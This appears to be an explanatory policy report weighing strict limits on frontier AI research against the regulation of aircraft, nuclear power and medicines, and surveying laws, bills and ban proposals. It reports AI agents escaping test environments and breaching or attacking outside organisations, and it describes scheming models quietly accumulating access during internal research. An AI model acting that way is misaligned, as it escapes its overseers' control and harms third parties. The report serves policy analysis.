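# Are strict limits on frontier AI research proportionate? A comparison with the regulation of existing technologies

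## What does it mean for a limit on AI research to be proportionate?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building them. Frontier AI research is the part of that work done before release, when a company trains a model, experiments on it and has its own staff use it, all with the aim of making that model or its successor more capable. A strict limit forbids, caps or delays this research, or requires the company to get permission first. A duty to report this research is milder.

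Whether a limit on AI research is proportionate is always an ethical question, and in some places it is also a legal one. Lawyers use the word for a test with fixed steps: a restriction must serve a legitimate aim, contribute to that aim, be no harsher than necessary, and not do more harm than its benefits justify. In public argument people use the word more loosely. Some mean that AI should face the kind of rules that aircraft and medicines face, while others mean that a particular rule would do more harm than good. These two claims require different evidence, and either can be true without the other.

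*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), an early policy paper on the subject, defined frontier models by danger as well as by ability. These were models that could, for example, evade human control or help a non-expert make a biological weapon. The word "could" was deliberate, because nobody can reliably predict which models will have such abilities. Many of the rules the paper proposed would therefore apply before anyone knew whether a model had them.

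### Research and release

Most safety rules govern products. A toaster company may build faulty toasters in its own workshop, and the product regulator steps in when it tries to sell one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces current AI rules to the same tradition and identifies three assumptions in it: that companies finish developing a product before they deploy it, that the danger comes from use by outsiders, and that legal duties should begin when the product enters the market.

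Frontier AI fits these assumptions badly. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. The internal version may have fewer restraints than the one customers get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to write experimental code or launch new training runs. Customers, journalists and rival firms find a model's faults once it is on sale, but nobody outside the company sees an internal model unless the company chooses to show it.

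*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI research inside a company could go badly wrong. In the first, a company unknowingly hands part of its AI research to a model that covertly pursues goals of its own, which researchers call scheming, and the model gathers access and resources while it works. In the second, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, and one company builds up enough power, unnoticed, to disrupt democratic institutions. Both scenarios are forecasts, and either could happen without a product launch.

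AI laboratories have already caused smaller harms. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, after an agent escaped its testing environment. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the European Commission had asked both companies for information and might open formal proceedings within weeks.

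It is unclear whether the Commission can do much about the summer's tests. The EU's AI Act exempts AI that companies develop and use solely for scientific research, and it mostly does not regulate testing before a model reaches the market or goes into service. Its drafters gave freedom of science as a reason. Lawyers think the exemption covers the summer's tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the case disagree, Stanciuc reported, and say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

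Regulation in some other dangerous fields begins before a product is sold. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies must send trial plans to the regulator before they test. A rule governing work inside an AI laboratory would therefore have precedents. California, New York and the EU already require plans and reports on the risks of internal use, but these are disclosure requirements rather than strict limits.

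### The proportionality test

German administrative courts developed the proportionality test in the late nineteenth century to limit police discretion. Germany's constitutional court later applied it to statutes that restrict fundamental rights, and it now binds European Union institutions. A court applying the test always examines a specific measure taken by the state. For a limit on AI research, it would ask whether that rule, given its effects, is an acceptable way of dealing with the danger, rather than whether AI is dangerous in general.

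Road deaths make a convenient example, with a speed limit and a complete ban on cars as the two candidate measures. Both have a legitimate aim, since preventing deaths is one. (Shielding domestic carmakers from foreign rivals, under cover of road safety, would not be.)

The next step is suitability, which *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains as a minimum level of effectiveness that the measure must reach consistently and systematically. Speed limits pass this test because slower cars kill fewer people. A ban on all cars would pass easily, but a ban on red cars would fail because people would drive cars of other colours instead.

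The next test is necessity, which a measure fails if a less restrictive one would be equally effective. A rule against driving after dark fails if headlamps prevent as many collisions. The ban on cars passes, even though speed limits are less restrictive, because speed limits prevent only some road deaths and a ban prevents nearly all of them.

Mougan and colleagues call a measure balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. A ban on cars fails this test. Without cars, ambulances could not reach patients and much of the countryside would be hard to live in. Nearly every society has judged that burden too great, and accepts a number of road deaths each year that it could in principle avoid.

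Opponents of strict limits on AI research often say that audits would suffice. They may mean that audits would prevent as much harm as a halt to research would. This is a factual claim, and if it is true, the halt fails the necessity test. Or they may mean that audits would prevent less harm than a halt would, but still enough. This is a claim about how much risk people should accept, so it belongs under balancing.

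No court or scientist can settle the second kind of claim alone. Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), officials must tailor protective measures to a "chosen level of protection", and choosing that level is a political responsibility. The precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not by itself rule out such measures. The Communication adds that a total ban may be out of proportion to a potential risk, but that in certain cases it is the only possible response.

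Balancing is hard in practice, even in small cases. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the EU's AI Office, use the proportionality test to ask which safety evaluations a regulator may demand from a developer. They compare three ways to measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap, but it shows the model where to look, so failure is reassuring while success is only weak evidence that the model could find flaws on its own. BountyBench is closer to real working conditions but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws and appears to cost the most.

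All three evaluation methods pass the necessity step, because for each one, neither of the others is as effective at a lower burden. The choice between them therefore depends on balancing benefit against burden. One option the paper suggests is to start with the least burdensome method and escalate if there are warning signs. It concedes that the final choice requires a value judgement, and that there are no good ways yet to measure benefit and burden. Balancing must be even harder for a halt to research, where the burden includes discoveries that nobody has made.

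### Consistency and justification

The Commission's guidance lists consistency, proportionality, and the weighing of costs and benefits separately. A measure is consistent if it is comparable in scope and nature to those that authorities have already taken in equivalent areas. Officials need a measure to be both consistent and worth its own costs, because it can be one without the other.

Suppose a town caps cars at 50 km/h but sets no limit for motorcycles. The town is treating like cases differently, yet the cap on cars may save enough lives to be well worth having. If a second town caps every vehicle at 10 km/h, its rule is consistent but still bad.

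Much of the argument about AI concerns only whether its rules are consistent with those for other products. Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* is the transcript of a debate on banning superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). In it, Tegmark, an MIT professor, complained that America regulates sandwiches more than superintelligence. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, replied that America overregulates sandwiches. His joke fully answers the complaint as Tegmark put it, because if the sandwich rules are excessive, copying them for AI only spreads the mistake. Similarly, knowing that AI faces lighter rules than medicines is not enough to decide which of the two sets of rules to change.

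Consistency with existing rules still matters, because they show what societies have been willing to give up for safety. A government that is stricter or more lenient with AI should explain why. But what counts as consistent depends on which technology AI is compared with. Tegmark compares frontier AI with drugs and aircraft. Ball compares it with computers, and argues that governments regulate the uses of a general-purpose technology rather than the technology itself. Food inspectors, for example, don't examine the computer a restaurant uses to order its ham.

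### Two arguments for limits

The equal-treatment argument is that AI should face the same kind of safety rules as other similarly dangerous technologies. Tegmark made this argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca), saying that a company should have to show independent, government-appointed experts that its product's benefits outweigh the harms. In the debate with Ball, he called this an "FDA for AI", after the American agency that approves medicines.

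Rules that require safety approval reverse the burden of proof, because the company must show that its product is safe, whereas normally someone else must show that it is dangerous. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary of the Commission's guidance, says Europe already does this for medicines, pesticides and food additives, but that authorities cannot extend it to all products. Equal treatment therefore supports safety approval for frontier AI if frontier AI should be classed with medicines and pesticides. Where an industry also needs approval for its trials or experiments, the argument can also support requiring approval for AI research.

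The comparison with existing regulated industries does not support a ban harsher than the rules those industries face. An approval rule might stop superintelligence in practice, if no company could show that it had such a system under control. Regulators would likewise refuse a drug with no safety data. But under an approval rule the company can reapply when it has the evidence, while an outright ban would apply regardless of the evidence.

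The exceptional-stakes argument is that AI should face stricter rules than other technologies because its worst outcomes are larger or cannot be undone. Tegmark also makes this argument. Governments introduced seat belts and speed limits after people had died in car accidents. He thinks this was a sensible way to learn, but not for a technology so powerful that one mistake is too many. Hydrogen bombs are past that point, and he would put superintelligence further past it. No company could pay for the damage from a mistake on that scale, and an extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

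Other advocates base their case on this point. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls it common sense to prevent superintelligence outright, given the risk of extinction. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that the bar for state intervention should not be low but argues that superintelligence clears any reasonable one. The page also cites the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent. That precedent supports a ban as equal treatment only for a reader who already accepts that superintelligence belongs with weapons of mass destruction and not with medicines.

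Advocates of strict limits often shift between arguing that AI should be regulated like other technologies and arguing that its exceptional stakes justify stricter rules. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Drug companies don't need public support to develop a drug. When Tegmark defended the call by describing how regulators approve medicines, Ball remarked that Tegmark was now proposing a licensing system, and Tegmark agreed that other technologies were his model. A licensing system may be a good idea, but the published call goes further, and only exceptional stakes could justify the difference.

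### The case against limits on research

Opponents of a ban on AI research regard it as a heavier burden than a ban on sales, because it stops people from finding something out. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, objects that proposals for a ban rest on speculation, would halt scientific progress and would break with a national tradition of free inquiry. It recommends audits of high-risk systems and monitoring of incidents instead. It also describes current AI systems as tools and not autonomous threats, which is harder to maintain after the break-outs of summer 2026. Still, those were intrusions into a handful of organisations, far short of the catastrophe that a ban is meant to prevent.

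The lost benefits are easy to undercount, because accident reports don't include patients who die for lack of a drug that nobody discovered. Ball asks his listeners to imagine a system that has largely solved mathematics, writes code and reasons about law better than any human, and speeds up science, including AI research. He expects something like it by about 2030 and sees nothing inherently dangerous in it. But a law that banned superintelligence would have to define the term, and many plausible definitions would cover this system.

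Tegmark argues that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept and require companies to show that their systems won't cause them. Ball doubts that the list would stay short. AI threatens many established businesses and professions, and he expects them to press for adding harms such as job losses until the regulator becomes a means of blocking change.

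Ball considers catastrophe possible but less likely than Tegmark does, and says that nobody has shown persuasively how extinction would come about. He grants that lawsuits are a poor remedy for rare, enormous harms, and that such harms are a classic case for preventive government action. But he objects to imposing a heavy and certain burden now on the basis of a forecast.

He also argues against a ban on research in particular, on the grounds that learning whether a superintelligent system is safe requires someone to build at least large parts of it and study them under constraint. If the ban exempts an approved group, that group holds a monopoly on a very powerful technology, which is itself dangerous. If it exempts no one, it is hard to see where the evidence for lifting the ban would come from.

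Tegmark would let companies keep building AI tools they can control, such as the protein-folding system AlphaFold, and hold back only the race to superintelligence. He would rather wait twenty years for superintelligence that is safe than have an unsafe version in three. For that to work, a regulator must know beforehand which training runs will produce a controllable tool, but Anderljung and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected.

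## What limits on frontier AI research exist or have been proposed?

No US federal, US state or EU rule requires a developer to get permission before it trains a frontier model. Most of the rules in force require companies to describe how they manage risk and to report serious incidents. Nearly all the strict limits are proposals, ranging from speed limits on AI systems that do AI research to a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

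### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump had that day ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the title has little to do with superintelligence in the usual sense.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. A company monitors its models, during training and after release, for dangerous abilities and attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board hears from all of them and makes sure that faults are fixed.

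The accord covers training, so it applies to research more directly than some binding laws do, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. He is also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

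The administration has been much tougher on finished models. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both off the market until the company had worked with officials on their security, Fortune (2026) reported. It did this without a licensing law, and it has kept its framework for testing new models secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" are the wrong way to regulate such an important technology. The export controls restricted the sale of the two existing models but not the training of their successors.

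### State disclosure laws

California's *SB 53*, passed in September 2025, was the first American law on frontier AI. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Crossing this compute threshold triggers duties, but the law does not limit how large a model a company may train. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

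These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The law counts only incidents in which a model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.

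Under SB 53, each company chooses its own capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it will add safeguards, and must comply with what it has published. A company does not have to promise to stop training at any threshold, but if it did, it would break the law by carrying on. It could still change the promise if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public does not see these summaries. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators removed them from the public disclosure rules while amending the bill, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law firm ZwillGen notes that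 this maximum applies to each violation. It equals 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer.

An earlier version of the bill, on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) page, would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators also dropped this requirement, and the final law only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face injured nobody. On a plain reading, it would therefore be reportable only if a model had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk, and it had happened outside a test designed to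 provoke such behaviour.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends disclosure laws as a way to gather evidence. It argues that early rules might entrench bad policy and late ones might leave people unprotected, but that making companies disclose what they know helps legislators write the next law. The report calls California's SB 53 a first step and says the state has yet to deal with recursive self-improvement.

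New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature first passed would also have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a version closer to California's, without that ban.

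California has since begun to build the auditing profession that such laws may need. Two laws from September 2026 set up state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, which would be a strict limit on the company's research.

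### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act carries much larger fines. It covers general-purpose models on the European market, wherever their developers are based. It places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends.

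The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, or order their withdrawal. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The research exemption may cover the summer's tests. A company training a commercial model can hardly claim the part of the exemption for purely scientific work. It can use the part for work before release, but only until the model goes on the market or into service.

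The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". On a broad reading, a company puts a new model into service when its own engineers start using it to write code. The exemption would end at that point, perhaps months before the model's release.

There are good arguments for a narrower reading. The definition covers AI systems, while the duties in question apply to models that a company places on the market. The definition also requires use in the Union, and most of the leading laboratories are in California. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exempts models used purely internally if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. That recital is much less helpful to a company that uses a model to write its next commercial model than to one that uses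 a model to sort its own invoices.

The exemption for work before release excludes testing in real-world conditions. Regulators wrote that exclusion with deliberate trials in mind, and it is unclear whether it applies to an agent that escaped a sealed environment. If the Commission opens formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it will have to take a position on some of these questions.

### Bills in Congress

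Congress has passed no comparable law. Lau and colleagues report that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. By early December, three proposals that were more ambitious were under consideration, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

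The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of them. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original version in July with Democratic and Republican cosponsors. It would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original bill as an attempt to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and her version sets no binding federal safety standards.

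Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. This is close to the "FDA for AI" that Tegmark wants, but the first check would come later than it does for drugs, because a laboratory could train a model and use it internally before it needed a licence. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. OpenAI advocated licensing early in the debate, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, before opinion moved towards publishing safety frameworks.

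The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three that clearly contains strict limits on research. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

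The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier development. Computing power is one such input, so the wording seems broad enough to allow a cap on the size of training runs. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. However, CAISI might never use these powers.

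The draft would allow emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. It has only one Republican backer, and its sponsors are still collecting comments on the text. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Outside Congress, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes hazard levels for AI modelled on nuclear and biosafety categories. Biosafety rules apply to laboratories and are stricter for more dangerous organisms. A comparable scheme for AI could apply to research before there is a product.

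### Speed limits

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants AI companies to slow down but not stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind about speed because AI systems were increasingly building their successors, which had made AI advance much faster since the summer. The Hugging Face breach had also shown him what a more capable swarm of agents might do.

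His September plan starts with outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees, an idea he takes from bank supervision. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to using such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match the commitment.

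The middle step may break antitrust law, because it involves competitors agreeing to slow down. Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on antitrust grounds within days of the essay's publication. Amodei had already written that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and would pace the frontier more generally. Such speed limits would be strict limits on research.

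Anthropic has started to apply some of these limits to itself. It has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models on 25 September. These measures delay research, but each company can end its own whenever it wants.

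Amodei still rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a pause by democracies alone. It is a weaker objection to a pause that China joins, where the difficulty is reaching and verifying an agreement. The lost benefits are also an objection to slowing down, though a weaker one than to a pause.

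He also thinks the 2023 calls for a pause came too early, because models then could barely act on their own. Studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Critics doubt that Anthropic's lobbying matches its leader's essays. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make blocking a dangerous release harder than it is now. The principles in the November essay go well beyond the FRONTIER Act, but they are an outline rather than a bill.

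### Caps and bans

Some campaigners want to stop work on superintelligence altogether. The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a ban until there is scientific consensus and public support, but it doesn't say who would decide that these conditions had been met. Because it is a call for a law rather than a draft of one, it has no penalties and no definition precise enough for a court to apply. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). The bill has not become law.

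The London campaign group ControlAI also calls for a ban. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which it published, proposes that governments prevent the development of superintelligence for twenty years. They would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems or that can break out of their environment, and would require licences for work on powerful models short of superintelligence. The ban on systems that can break out would cause companies more difficulty now than in 2024, because several have reported models that broke out.

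The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of Yudkowsky and Soares. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ operations. This cap uses the same unit as the thresholds in California and Europe, but it is a ceiling. It is also far lower than those thresholds, and California's law begins to apply at a hundred times that amount. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train a model with that much compute again. People could keep using existing models.

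Smaller training runs would be legal under supervision, and governments would track the advanced chips needed for large ones. MIRI expects researchers to find ways to get more ability from less computation, which would gradually make a fixed cap less effective. The draft treaty would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, so a scientist could break the law by developing a better algorithm, even without a large computer. No government has adopted the draft.

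The table sorts the main measures by status as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Main content | Strict limit on research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Agreed, voluntary | Monitoring, auditors, board oversight | No |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Published framework, reports on internal use and incidents | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted, effective January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | No |
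| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Evaluations, power to block dangerous models | No |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Licence before release | No, on release only |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Tests before internal use, bounds on capability growth | Yes |
| Amodei's principles | Outline | Evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement | Yes |
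| Sanders–Casar bill | Announced | Ban on superintelligence | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute statement | Public call | Ban until two conditions are met | Yes |
| ControlAI's plan | Campaign | Twenty-year ban, licensing below it | Yes |
| MIRI's treaty | Draft | Compute cap, ban on some research | Yes |

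## How strictly are other dangerous technologies regulated?

Tegmark's line about sandwiches has spread widely. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, used a version of it in a 2025 TED talk, according to Video Highlight's summary of the talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*. A newspaper commentary, Times Union's *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (2025), uses tacos instead and notes that a seller in New York needs a licence, a food safety course and a health inspection.

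The comparison is right about timing, because a taco seller needs permission before the first sale and an AI company needs none before it trains a model. In Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, another transcript of their debate, Ball objected that "tons of binding regulations" already apply to frontier AI in America, and Tegmark replied that none of them stops a company from launching a product. Both had a point, because a court can make a company pay for harm even if no official had to approve the release. Tegmark's reply is weaker now than it was in 2025, since export controls took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026.

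The number of rules is a poor measure of strictness. A food-safety course and an inspection cost a taco seller little, but for decades New York City also capped the number of food-cart permits, which kept out thousands of people who could have passed the inspection. The inspector checks the cart for known hazards, such as meat stored too warm, and the seller doesn't have to prove that tacos are safe. It is more useful to compare who has to prove what, at which stage and at what cost, and what happens after an accident.

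### Aircraft

Nobody may operate a civil aircraft in the United States without an airworthiness certificate, a requirement that the National Academies trace to the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The manufacturer of a new type of aircraft must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets FAA standards. FAA engineers review the design and how the manufacturer plans to prove that it complies. The aircraft then undergoes ground and flight tests.

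The FAA says that certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, and certifying a major change to an existing type takes three to five. Surf Wiki's *Type certificate* puts the cost at about $1 million for the smallest aircraft and $25 million for a general aviation aircraft. Certifying an airliner costs far more.

The FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to do part of this work, inspecting aircraft and issuing certificates on its behalf. It denies that this lets companies certify themselves, saying that it oversees these employees and stays directly involved in testing new technology.

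The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known failure of this system. The FAA spent about five years certifying the aircraft, finishing in March 2017. FAA pilots tested its flight controls in the air, including MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, MCAS had acted on false readings from a single sensor.

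*AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's current guidance on system safety, requires aircraft designers to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, and to make sure that the failure is not catastrophic. The same principle applied when Boeing designed the MAX. But Boeing had rated an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic, because it expected pilots to correct the problem within seconds.

After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about fifteen more over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the fleet only after a second crash, and the grounding lasted twenty months. Congress then tightened the rules on delegation and ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture, which produced 53 recommendations for the company and the FAA. Years of review before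 approval had missed the fault, so passengers' safety depended on the FAA's power to ground aircraft it had already approved.

### Nuclear power

A company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it starts building a reactor in the United States. Traditionally it needed a second licence to run the plant, though since 1989 it has been able to apply for both at once. The company must submit a detailed analysis of possible accidents and of the systems that would contain them. The commission's staff check the analysis and bill the company for their time.

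NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, spent about $500 million preparing its first application for design approval. It applied at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. Its first American project collapsed later that year because costs had risen.

Tegmark said in the debate that, by law, a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does use that figure as a benchmark, but no statute contains it. The commission's formal goals, set in 1986, are that reactor accidents should add no more than a thousandth to a neighbour's existing risk of accidental death, and that a plant should add no more than a thousandth to the existing risk of fatal cancer. Because these goals are hard to apply directly, the staff use the simpler benchmark of a one-in-10,000 chance of severe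 core damage per reactor per year.

The United States has about 94 reactors, so if each exactly met the benchmark, one would suffer severe core damage about once a century. The worldwide rate has been higher, at about one per 4,000 reactor-years, although the damaged reactors were all old designs. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, and at least five have had severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima).

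After a nuclear accident, regulators change the rules for other plants too. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody directly, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and rewrote its requirements for operator training and emergency planning. After Fukushima, it ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power.

Each operator must also buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all operators contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together total roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for any damage above that amount.

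### Medicines

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls the system for medicines "approval regulation". The company must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. A company first tests a drug on animals, and must submit its plans to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving the drug to people. Phase I trials look for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then sends the FDA a very large dossier and may not sell the drug until the agency approves it.

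Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of getting a drug approved comes from the trials, and little from the FDA's decision. Trials typically take six to eight years, while the FDA aims to decide on a standard application within about a year. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach the market. In 2020, Wouters and colleagues estimated that the median new drug cost about $1 billion to develop, including the cost of failed drugs. In 2016, DiMasi and colleagues estimated the average at $2.6 billion.

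After approving a drug, the FDA inspects factories, collects reports of side effects, and can order further studies or take the drug off the market. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a rich company depends on the regulator for its future profits and has a strong reason to behave well.

Tegmark's main example is thalidomide, a drug that women took for morning sickness. He said it caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs, but the true figure is at most a few dozen in the United States and around 10,000 worldwide. The American figure is so low because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the drug without better evidence. Most of the American victims' mothers had received it as trial samples, which doctors could then hand out with little oversight. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring proof that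 drugs work and the consent of trial participants. The real history supports an approval agency better than Tegmark's version does, since countries that approved thalidomide suffered far more than the United States.

### Numerical limits on risk

Some regulators also state how much risk they will accept. The best-known figure comes from aviation. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour (cited in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The FAA defines this as an average. Engineers predict how many times the failure will occur over the whole life of all aircraft of that type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

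The limit applies to each kind of failure separately. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall objective is less than one accident from system failures per 10 million flight-hours. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 kinds of failure that could cause a fatal accident, so the limit for each is a hundredth of the overall rate.

If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they will fly 375 million hours in total. Over that time, a given failure that is as frequent as the limit allows would occur 0.375 times on average. This fits the European guidance quoted by the training firm Sassofia (2024), in which such failures are ones that engineers do not expect to see in the entire operational life of a type.

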